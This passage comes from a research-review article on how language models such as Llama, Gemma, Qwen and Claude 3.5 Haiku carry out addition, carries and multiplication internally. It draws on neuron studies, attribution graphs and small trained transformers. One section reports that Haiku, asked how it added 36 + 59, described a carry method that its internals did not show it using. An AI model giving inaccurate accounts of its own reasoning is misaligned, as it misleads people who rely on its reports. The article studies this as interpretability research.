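Two of the 28 neurons have period 2. One responds when an even number and an odd number are added, and the other responds when both are even. Without these two neurons, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers that are odd when they should be even, or the reverse. Nikankin and colleagues' account, in which the neurons apply remainder rules, predicts these errors, and so does Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix account, in which the neurons supply the shortest wave in the code for the sum.

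For other neurons, the descriptions can make different predictions:

| Question | If the neuron applies a rule | If it supplies a wave |
|---|---|---|
| How does its response change with the number? | It is on for numbers that fit and off for the rest | It rises and falls gradually |
| Does a neuron for results around 165 also respond around 65? | No | Yes, if its period is 100 |
| Which remainders matter? | Possibly any, including those for 3 or 7 | Mainly those that fit a base-10 system |
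| How do related neurons work together? | Each adds support for certain answers | Their outputs add up to an angle |

The layer-18 evidence mostly favours the wave account. The neurons' responses repeat at regular intervals, the probes detected mainly base-10 periods, and the neurons in each group write to a shared circle. The wave account also explains the confusion between 14 and 114, which we would not expect from a list of separate rules.

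Rules seem to fit some later neurons better than waves do. A single wave of period 100 can't explain Nikankin and colleagues' layer-31 neuron for the 250s, because it would favour the 150s just as much. Their rules for divisibility by 8 and by 13 don't fit the periods that Feucht and colleagues found for addition either. Both accounts could be right if the model first writes the sum as a set of waves and later neurons convert it into support for particular answers. This would resemble the last two stages that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J.

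None of these experiments cleanly separates the accounts. A neuron that follows a wave of period 5 could also pass Nikankin and colleagues' 60% threshold for a remainder rule, so their labels can't tell the two apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted waves preserved most of GPT-J's performance, but they didn't compare the waves with on-off rules. A better test, which none of the three studies ran, would replace the same neurons' activations with waves in one run and with rules in another, then compare the model's accuracy.

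It is also unclear how far the wave account extends beyond Llama. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the result in Llama3.1-8B and Google's Gemma4-12B-it. Patching only the 11 directions closest to the periodic code produced about 84% of the full effect in Llama, but only about 23% in Gemma. Moving the result along the circles made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

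Gemma's internal states still contain clear circles with period 10, so a researcher relying on plots or probes could easily conclude that both models add the same way. The arrows in layer 18 may therefore describe Llama well but not language models in general.

### Reuse across words, code and images

Unlike the calendar experiments, which varied the subject of the question, Naganna and colleagues varied its format. They ranked Llama-3-8B's neurons from layer 16 on by importance, separately for symbols, code and word problems, and compared the lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they made the lists longer. The most important neurons were therefore the most widely shared, while many of the less important ones were specific to one format.

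They then replaced the activation of every late MLP neuron that was not on all three lists with its average. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer left intact, the model kept nearly all of its faithfulness on addition and subtraction. Faithfulness on multiplication and division recovered more gradually as more neurons were kept. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. As in the layer 18 experiments, they left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the results don't show that the model parses a word problem the same way as a symbolic sum.

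The model's accuracy still depends on the format. When Naganna and colleagues tested multiplication, Llama-3-8B solved 97% of the problems written in code, 75% of those in symbols and 65% of those in words. But in all three formats, a probe could first read most answers at layer 19. Anthropic's researchers also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses addition features in different contexts.

Juan and colleagues compared arithmetic in text and in images. Gemma4-12B-it can reach 52 by reading "17 + 35" as text or "91 − 39" in a picture. For each combination of medium and operation, they found 22 directions near the end of the network that control the answer. They then used the directions from one combination to patch another. On their scale, 0% is the effect of random directions and 100% is the effect of the directions learned for the combination being patched.

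Directions transferred fairly well between addition and subtraction within the same medium, at 77%, but only 53% between text and images for the same operation. A rotation combined with a single change of scale raised the 53% to 91% on problems not used to fit it. Rotation alone gave 72%, and rescaling alone gave less than 1%. Gemma therefore seems to arrange numbers in the same pattern for text and images but along different directions.

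This is weaker evidence of reuse than the 28 neurons. The researchers measured layer 43 of 48, by which point the model has already computed the result, so different neurons could have calculated it for each medium. A probe or patch trained on text could also miss much of the information in an image, even though the underlying pattern is the same.

The same experiments suggest that Gemma, which writes numbers one digit at a time, computes more of the answer than it needs for the next digit. Of the 22 directions, 13 have almost no effect on that digit. When two results had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping the content of these 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to match the other result in 78% of cases. Baeumel and colleagues had found no group of neurons for the units digit in Gemma 2 9B's first pass, but they studied an older model and three-digit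 results.

### Circuits depend on the prompts used to find them

To find a circuit, researchers usually choose one set of prompts and average over it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how much the result depends on that choice. For arithmetic, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sums of two numbers, sums of three numbers, and two-number sums in three wordings. They found a circuit for each set by keeping the 5% of connections between components that mattered most, then tested each circuit on the other sets.

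The researchers compared five pairs of prompt sets, with the two sets in each pair differing in one respect. In three pairs, the circuit for each set also worked on the other. In the remaining two, only one of the circuits did. For example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not work on sums of three. The researchers counted a transfer as a failure when faithfulness fell by more than ordinary sampling variation, which for arithmetic was at most about 3 percentage points, so a fairly small loss could count.

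Arithmetic was more consistent than most of the tasks in the study. Across all four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. Arithmetic's greater consistency supports the idea that Llama uses much of the same machinery for differently worded sums, although a circuit found with one kind of prompt may leave out parts needed for another.

Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit can score well while combining unrelated mechanisms. They mixed sums with questions about which object was in which box. A circuit for the sums alone scored 0.92 on sums but −0.17 on the box questions, which is worse than having no circuit. A circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70. About 15% of the mixed circuit's connections came only from the arithmetic circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and most of the rest were common to both. But with a cruder method of ranking connections,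 the mixed circuit covered only the sums.

The same problem could occur within arithmetic. If a model recalled familiar sums and calculated unfamiliar ones, a single circuit found for all sums could contain both mechanisms and still have high faithfulness. Rai and colleagues varied the wording and the number of terms, but did not compare familiar sums with unfamiliar ones.

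## Lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method that traces one prompt at a time instead of averaging over many. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, with addition as one of its examples. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a wider range of tasks, including addition. Both papers trace "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, and report lookup features. These features respond to a particular combination of properties, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and favour answers with the matching last digit, here 5.

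### How an attribution graph is made

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and trace its features instead. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The researchers train the transcoder to reproduce the original MLPs' outputs with as few active features as possible. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

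The copy is imperfect, with a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku. In a smaller model with 18 layers, a network running on the copy gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as error terms, which nobody can interpret, and reuse the attention patterns from the original run. The resulting network gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

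With attention fixed, the effect of a source feature *s* on a later feature *t* is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here *a*<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the source feature and *w* is the strength of the connection. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its input. An attribution graph maps these effects from the prompt's tokens to the answer. The researchers keep only the most influential features, typically about a tenth of the total, and group similar ones by hand.

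The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change a group of features inside Haiku itself, usually by reversing their activations, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also can't explain why an attention head copies from one token rather than another. This is a smaller problem for addition than for many tasks, because most of the computation seems to happen after the numbers have reached the equals sign.

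### 36 + 59 along two paths

The researchers recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, then plotted the results on a grid with one number along each axis. A feature that depends on the total appears as a diagonal line, and one that depends on both last digits appears as a regular pattern of points. The researchers used the plots to correct some of their labels. From ordinary text alone, they had mistaken a feature for the last digits 6 and 9 for one that responds to any sum ending in 5.

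In the graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit of the sum and the other estimates the sum's size. Each path begins with features for a single number, continues with lookup features for a pair of numbers, and ends with features for the sum.

| The feature depends on | Last-digit path | Size path |
|---|---|---|
| One number | it ends in 9 | it is near 57 |
| Both numbers | they end in 6 and 9 | they are near 36 and near 60 |
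| The sum | it ends in 5 | it is near 92 |

The labels in the size path are approximate, so 59 can count as near both 57 and 60. Ameisen and colleagues divide this path into a rough estimate and a somewhat more precise one.

Neither path alone is enough to produce 95. But 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92, so knowing the last digit corrects the estimate, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Together, the two paths activate a feature for numbers whose last two digits are 95, which makes the model more likely to output 95. Almost none of the addition features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

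### Why the model needs features for pairs

It might seem simpler for one feature to recognize every sum ending in 5 directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show why a feature that merely adds up its inputs can't do this. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the input to such a feature, made up of one amount that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

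because both sides contain the same four amounts. Suppose the feature is active whenever its input is positive, and it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither equals 5.

The model can get around this limit in two steps. Separate features first detect suitable pairs, and a later feature then responds if any of those features is active. The connections between features fit this arrangement, since features that favour numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on. These connections are the same for every prompt, which is some evidence that the mechanism extends beyond 36 + 59.

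### Disrupting one path at a time

When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the size path stayed mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Haiku then confidently answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into patterns in such errors. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had used the remaining 9 twice, but reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give 92.

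Reversing the rough size features instead weakened the size path and left the last-digit path alone. When the researchers reversed the lookup features for 6 and 9, the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers. A range that narrow contains at most one number ending in 5, so the size path seems precise enough for the last digit to determine the answer.

These results are hard to explain with a table of whole sums. An entry for 36 + 59 would store 95 as a unit, so there would be no reason for one intervention to remove its last digit and another to remove its size.

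### 100 entries or 10,000

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. That table has 100 ordered pairs of last digits (10 × 10), while a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 (100 × 100). If each entry covered both orders, as the feature for 6 and 9 does, the totals would be 55 and 5,050. For numbers up to 999, the last-digit table would stay the same size, but the table of whole sums would grow to a million pairs.

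The entry for 6 and 9 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums, including 36 + 59 = 95 and 16 + 29 = 45, and supplies the final 5 in both answers. To use it, the model has to extract the last digits of the two numbers, estimate the size of the sum separately and combine the results. The entry is therefore a stored fact used as one step in working out an answer, as in column addition.

Such a mechanism should also work on sums that weren't in Haiku's training text, but the Anthropic papers don't test this directly because they don't separate those sums from the ones that were.

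The model has to store more than the last-digit table. The size path has its own lookup features, which are harder to count because their ranges overlap. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition, far more than 100 but well below 10,000. They call the mechanism a "graph of heuristics" because it resembles Nikankin and colleagues' bag of rules but also shows how simple rules feed into more precise ones.

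### Start times, costs and journal volumes

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't ask for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found these examples in public datasets:

- **Astronomical measurements:** Earlier observation periods lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the current one started at minute 6. The feature is active where the model predicts that it will end at minute 45.
- **A table of monthly costs:** The cost rises by about $9,000 a month, and the entry after $26,880 is $35,820.
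- **Academic citations:** The text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. With one volume a year, the date is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

Of these, the citation best distinguishes calculation from memory, because a model could easily have memorized the date of a published volume. Its attribution graph contains five features that also appear in the simple sums. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

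Suppressing the lookup feature in Haiku changed the predicted year, mostly by affecting the later sum features. Replacing it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. The prediction therefore depends on an addition step, at least for this citation, though the model could also have memorized the date. In an experiment that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found a direct shortcut to "Austin" working alongside a two-step route through "Texas".

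The result of a lookup can also be an intermediate value. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Other features signal that the expression has another step, so the features for 4 + 5 also activate a route that uses the 9 to reach 27. This account comes from the graph alone, so it is more tentative than the result for the citation.

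### The carry that Haiku describes

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, so it couldn't write out any steps. After it answered 95, they asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation showed no carry and contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the short prompt. As the reply says, the model combines 6 and 9, but the graph shows it estimating the size of the answer from rough values of the whole numbers, not from adding the tens digits and a carry. The interventions support this. In column addition, the tens digit depends on whether the units produce a carry, so disrupting the units should also affect the tens. But in Haiku, disrupting the last-digit path left the size features mostly intact.

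Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating training text that describes the method taught in school. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to predict correct answers, which did not require it to use the method it describes.

The evidence comes from one conversation, and the graph is incomplete, so a carry could be hidden in the error terms. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a model's description of its method as evidence about whether it computed an answer or looked it up. The result doesn't extend to cases where a model writes out the carry before it answers.

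### Matching neurons in Llama

The graphs don't show whether the features exist in Haiku or come partly from how researchers trained the substitute. The transcoder's training favours a small number of active features, so it might break a smooth, wave-like computation into separate pieces that look like table entries. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Some features resemble the periodic neurons in GPT-J, while others, such as those for sums starting with 9, don't fit a wave description.

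Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than a trained substitute. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output on the same 10,000 sums. For each possible last digit, they calculated how reliably a neuron's contribution separated sums ending in that digit from all others. A score of 1 or 0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

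Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron scoring 0.9 or higher for each of the ten last digits. The best neuron for sums ending in 5 scored 0.995. It accounted for about 1.9% of the traced output on those sums and almost none on other sums. Neurons for the tens digit were less precise. The researchers suggest that these neurons may track the approximate size of the sum, which would match the other path in Haiku. An automatic labelling system labelled one neuron for sums ending in 7 as responding to years such as 2017, so neurons that help with addition in Llama may also be active in text about dates.

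These results make it much less likely that the sum features are artefacts of Anthropic's transcoder, because similar features appear in another company's model when no transcoder is used. They don't confirm the lookup step, because Arora and colleagues looked for neurons tied to properties of the sum, not to pairs such as 6 and 9, and for addition they report estimated contributions but no interventions. The closest known counterpart to a lookup feature in Llama is the period-5 neuron among the 28 shared neurons in layer 18, but it covers four pairs of last digits. Llama's gated neurons also do more than add up their inputs, so the argument that a model needs a separate step for pairs doesn't apply to them.

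Arora and colleagues also searched for neurons tied to remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found clear cases only for 2 and 5. One neuron also qualified for 4, because it separates odd sums from even ones. This result fits the base-10 waves in layer 18 better than it fits Nikankin and colleagues' longer list of remainder rules, although that list covered all four arithmetic operations.

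Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 openly available transcoders with the models they imitate. In the later layers, roughly half of the active features closely matched a single neuron, but such matches were rare in early layers. The features that matched a neuron usually reappeared when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the others varied much more. If Anthropic's transcoder is similar, its late features for sums are probably more reliable than the features for pairs that feed into them.

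The strongest evidence for the lookup features comes from the interventions on Haiku itself, especially the swap that changed the date Haiku gave for the journal volume. This result means that the model's later layers use information about the pair of last digits, even if Haiku spreads this information over many neurons.

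## Carries and sums of many digits

Each extra digit makes a table of all possible sums a hundred times larger, so the table has 10 billion entries for five-digit numbers and 10<sup>20</sup> for ten-digit numbers. Training text can contain only a tiny fraction of the ten-digit sums, so a model that reliably adds long numbers can't be retrieving whole sums. Long numbers are therefore a better test than short problems such as "36 + 59 =".

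Long sums are also harder to compute from left to right, the order in which a language model writes. People learn to start with the units and pass carries to the left, but a model has to allow for carries from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet.

In 147 + 253, the units add up to 10, so a 1 carries to the tens. The tens add up to 9, the carry makes that 10, and another 1 carries to the hundreds, giving 400. In 147 + 252, the units add up to only 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 399. The tens add up to 9 in both sums before any carry, so looking one column to the right of the hundreds is not enough to determine the leading digit.

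A column that adds up to 10 or more always sends a carry to the left, and a column that adds up to 8 or less never does. A column that adds up to 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. The carry into any column depends on the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 only a tenth of the time, so a model could ignore carries that pass through these columns and still get most sums right.

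### Small transformers that learn to carry

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. It saw 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums and learned to answer new ones with low loss. It works out each answer digit separately, one step before writing it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads supply information about three neighbouring columns:

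- **The digit's own column:** the last digit of the column's sum, which has ten possible values.
- **The next column to the right:** whether it carries, adds up to 9, or does neither.
- **The column after that:** whether it carries.

These make 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorized the correct digit for each, but they did not test this. If they are right, the network uses a 60-entry table as one step of a procedure, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use its table of last digits.

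Three columns are enough for 45 + 55 = 100 and 147 + 253 = 400, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9. The network is unreliable on sums like 445 + 555 = 1000, which need more than three columns because the carry passes through two such columns. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reproduced the one-layer network and found that it got 1.26% of a million test sums wrong. A carry passes through two or more of these columns in about 1.35% of random five-digit sums, so such sums could account for nearly all the errors.

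Adding a second layer fixed the problem, but giving the one-layer network more attention heads or more cascades to train on did not. A network with two layers and three heads made no errors in a million five-digit sums.

Quirke and colleagues describe the improved method with a three-valued code for each column *n*, where *d* and *d′* are the two digits:

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_n + d'_n \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{if } d_n + d'_n \le 8 \\ U & \text{if } d_n + d'_n = 9 \end{cases}$$

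*U* means the carry is still uncertain. In the units column, a sum of 9 gets the code 0 because nothing comes in from the right. The carry into any other column is the code of the next column to its right. If that code is *U*, the method keeps moving right until it reaches a 0 or a 1, and uses that. In 147 + 253, the tens have the code *U* and the units have the code 1, so the hundreds receive a carry and the first digit of the answer is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

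Patching supports this account. Changing only the carry that decides an answer digit flipped that digit, while control patches that left the carry the same did not. In a five-digit network, the researchers matched 48 of the 152 components to the method and set the rest to their average values. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when 48 random components were left intact instead. Under a harsher form of ablation, the network kept 62% of its accuracy with the matched components.

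They trained 46 networks, and every accurate one that could add had the components that the method requires, though these were in different heads in different networks. They ran the detailed patching experiments on only four networks, and could not establish which component picks out the deciding column.

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that other two-layer networks split up addition in a similar way. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determines which columns need a carry, and the final MLP adds it. The paper also reports suggestive evidence of this arrangement in three language models with seven billion parameters each.

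A language model's training puts less pressure on it to learn a complete method, because the hard cases are rare in ordinary sums. Quirke and colleagues modified 60% of their training examples to include more of these cases. In random ten-digit sums, the longest carry cascades they tracked occur about three times in 10,000.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that pretrained models use a shortcut, in which the model estimates the carry from the next column alone. If that column's digits add up to *t*, the carry out of it must be between

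$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{and} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and *c*<sub>max</sub> is the largest carry that could come in, which is 1 for a sum of two numbers. If the two values agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the shortcut picks one at random. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13 and both values are 1. In 147 + 253, the values are 0 and 1.

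The researchers tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which use one token per digit, on 100 sums of each type. The table shows how often the models predicted the leading digit correctly.

| Tens column | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Above 9 | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
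| Exactly 9, with no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

The last row is the best evidence for the shortcut. Those sums have no carries, so a model that only had trouble with carries should get them right. But both models scored clearly above the 50% or so expected from guessing, so they probably have some information about the units.

The models' overall accuracy suggests the same. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the shortcut would get the leading digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. Their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but with random digits, 9 is the most common sum and the shortcut would score about 95%. Three of the four measured scores are higher than that.

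Adding more numbers at once makes carries harder to predict, because four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3. The next table shows how often the whole answer was right for sums of three-digit numbers, with one solved example in the prompt.

| Numbers added | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 79.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 43.7% | 54.5% | 59.9% |
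| 5 | 15.5% | 24.5% | 25.1% |

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the decline to limited lookahead, but that can be only part of the reason. The units digit never receives a carry, yet when adding four numbers, Gemma got it right only 73% of the time and Mistral 66%. The models must also make mistakes within a single column.

### One digit per token or three

Llama-3-8B got the leading digit right every time when the tens digits added up to 9. It writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to determine all three digits in a single pass. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations during that pass and could recover every digit of the answer. In Mistral and Gemma, which have to produce only the leading digit at that point, probes predicted the tens digit fairly well but got the units digit right less than 24% of the time.

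With six-digit numbers, Llama has to write the answer as two tokens, and the same problem arises at the boundary between them. In 111,721 + 111,435, the hundreds carry directly into the first token, and Llama did well on sums of this type. In 111,382 + 111,634, the hundreds add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply on these sums. Llama can therefore handle a cascade within a token but often misses one that crosses from one token to the other. The experiment did not include sums in which the hundreds add up to 9 and nothing carries, so it doesn't show whether Llama adds the carry at random when the hundreds add up to 9 or always omits it.

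How a tokenizer groups digits also affects arithmetic. If it groups them from the left, 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and to add 567 the model must line up the 4 with the last digit of 567. Baeumel and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse, who found that grouping from the right improves arithmetic, and Lee and colleagues, who found that single-digit tokens work best for simple arithmetic. Llama's lead over Mistral and Gemma does not contradict this, because the three models differ in many ways besides how they tokenize numbers.

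It is less clear how Llama handles carries within a token. In a later study, *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the group of neurons for the units digit also controls the carry. They copied the group's activations from 347 + 415, where the units add to 12, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 572 if the group controls only its own digit, or 582 if it also controls the carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. Copying the tens group from a sum with a carry likewise changed the tens digit but mostly left the hundreds digit unchanged.

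The researchers conclude that another part of the network probably handles carries. But they identified the groups using only sums without carries, so their method could not have found neurons that respond specifically to a carry.

Gemma 2 9B has no units group during the first pass, which fits the one-column shortcut. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the short-lived tens group may determine whether a carry is coming.

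### Carries as an approximate quantity

The one-column shortcut treats a carry as either known or unknown. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. If *r*<sub>j</sub> is the sum of the digits in the column *j* places to the right, the carry potential is

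$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^{\,j}}$$

For the hundreds digit of 147 + 253, this is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.00, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 252 it is 0.99, so the carry is 0. A model with a slightly inaccurate estimate could easily confuse the two. If the error in the estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

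where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*.

Wen and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-4B, which uses one token per digit, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were most common when Φ was close to a whole number and rarest when it was about halfway between two. The formula fitted this pattern fairly well (*R*² = 0.80) with σ at about 0.05. σ rose to 0.12 with four addends and 0.25 with five.

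The next table applies the formula to shorter sums. The noise level comes from a different task, so the percentages only illustrate the pattern.

| Sum | Φ for the hundreds digit | Chance of a wrong carry if σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 1.40 | almost 0% |
| 147 + 253 = 400 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 147 + 252 = 399 | 0.99 | 42% |
| 140 + 250 = 390 | 0.90 | 2% |

Under the one-column shortcut, the last three sums would be equally hard, because their tens digits all add up to 9. Under Wen and colleagues' account, the units still matter a little, which would explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than guessing. It would also explain why probes could hardly read the units digit, since the units contribute so little to Φ. Comparing accuracy on sums like 147 + 252 and 140 + 250 would directly test the two accounts.

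Other evidence suggests that carries are the main source of Qwen's errors. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read a column's sum and the incoming carry from the last layer, then calculated the answer digit from the two readings. They got 96.0% of digits right when they replaced the carry reading with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they replaced the column-sum reading with the true sum. The model therefore seems to add the digits in a column more reliably than it estimates the carry.

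They also tried to change the carry directly by pushing the last layer's state from the average for answers of 4 with a carry of 1 towards the average for answers of 5 with a carry of 2. This turned 4s into 5s, and states close to the boundary needed a smaller push. But the two averages also differ in the answer digit, so a push in that direction would probably favour 5 even if the model didn't represent carries. The pattern of errors is better evidence, though it comes mostly from one small model and doesn't show which components produce the estimate.

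A model that used an approximate carry would combine an exact result for one column with a rough estimate of everything else. This would fit the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What accuracy on longer sums shows

Quirke and colleagues trained a separate two-layer network for each length of number, and accuracy didn't decline steadily as the numbers got longer. The networks for 5 to 13 digits each made between zero and three errors per million sums, the 14-digit network made 199, and the 15-digit network made 10. Because each network was trained on a single length, these figures don't show whether a network that has learned to add eight-digit numbers can also add nine-digit ones.

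In a recent test, Wen and colleagues told the pretrained model Qwen3-4B to add three numbers and output only the sum, and 86.26% of its digits were right. If each digit of a ten-digit answer independently had that chance of being right, about 23% of answers would be completely correct. The result is weak evidence of how well the largest current models add two numbers, because Qwen3-4B is small and was adding three.

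A sharp fall in accuracy with length would be evidence against a procedure that works for numbers of any size, but not necessarily evidence for a lookup table. If a model looked up whole sums, its accuracy should drop to almost nothing within a few digits, because the share of sums that appear in the training text shrinks so quickly. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to choose three ten-digit numbers, so Qwen can have stored only a tiny fraction of the sums, yet it gets most digits right.

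Limited depth could also cause a sharp fall in accuracy. A network that resolves one column per layer would fail on any cascade longer than its number of layers, even if each step were correct. The one-layer network's failures on long cascades disappeared with a second layer, which shows that depth can matter in this way. But a network does not need a layer for every column, because it can combine the three-valued codes in pairs and keep combining the results, which takes only three rounds for eight columns.

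The kinds of sum a model gets wrong are therefore more informative than how quickly its accuracy falls. Errors that cluster where columns add up to 9 suggest that the model adds column by column and has trouble with carries. If it relied on stored sums, its errors should depend on how often the numbers appeared together in its training text.

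## Multiplication

A language model may use different methods for 7 × 6, 17 × 36 and 4712 × 3685. A model could store all 100 one-digit products, as well as the larger products that still fit in a single token (up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B). But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that multiplies them reliably has to build most answers from smaller parts.

### 47 × 36 by columns

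| Column | One-digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1692. To get it this way, a network needs four one-digit products, has to assign each to the right column, and must keep a total for every column. If *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units as 0, the total for column *k* is

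$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest is the carry. In a product of four-digit numbers, the carry can be as high as 35, compared with 1 in a sum of two numbers.

The middle digits of a product are the hardest to get right. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate of size is often enough for the first digit, but neither shortcut works for the middle digits. For two four-digit numbers, the thousands column contains four one-digit products, and the carry into it depends on six more. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, a 2024 paper on small networks, the two middle digits were the least accurate in products of five-digit numbers, because the most partial products overlap there.

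### Products that fit into one token

Nikankin and colleagues found the same main kinds of rule neuron for multiplication as for addition. Remainder rules suit multiplication well because the remainders of two numbers determine the remainder of their product. For example, 17 leaves 2 after division by 5 and 36 leaves 1, so their product, 612, leaves 2 × 1 = 2. A range rule can then exclude most of the other numbers with that remainder.

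In Llama3-8B, the circuit for multiplication needs 20 attention heads, compared with six for each of the other operations. Its faithfulness is 0.90, compared with 0.97 for addition. The researchers don't explain what the extra heads contribute.

The evidence against a lookup table is also weaker than for addition, where the problems far outnumber the neurons. With numbers up to 300 and products up to 1,000, there are only about 5,800 multiplication problems, or 2,900 if 17 × 36 and 36 × 17 share an entry. The circuit's 3,200 neurons would be enough for one neuron per shared entry. The main reason to doubt a table is that so many of the neurons respond to broad properties.

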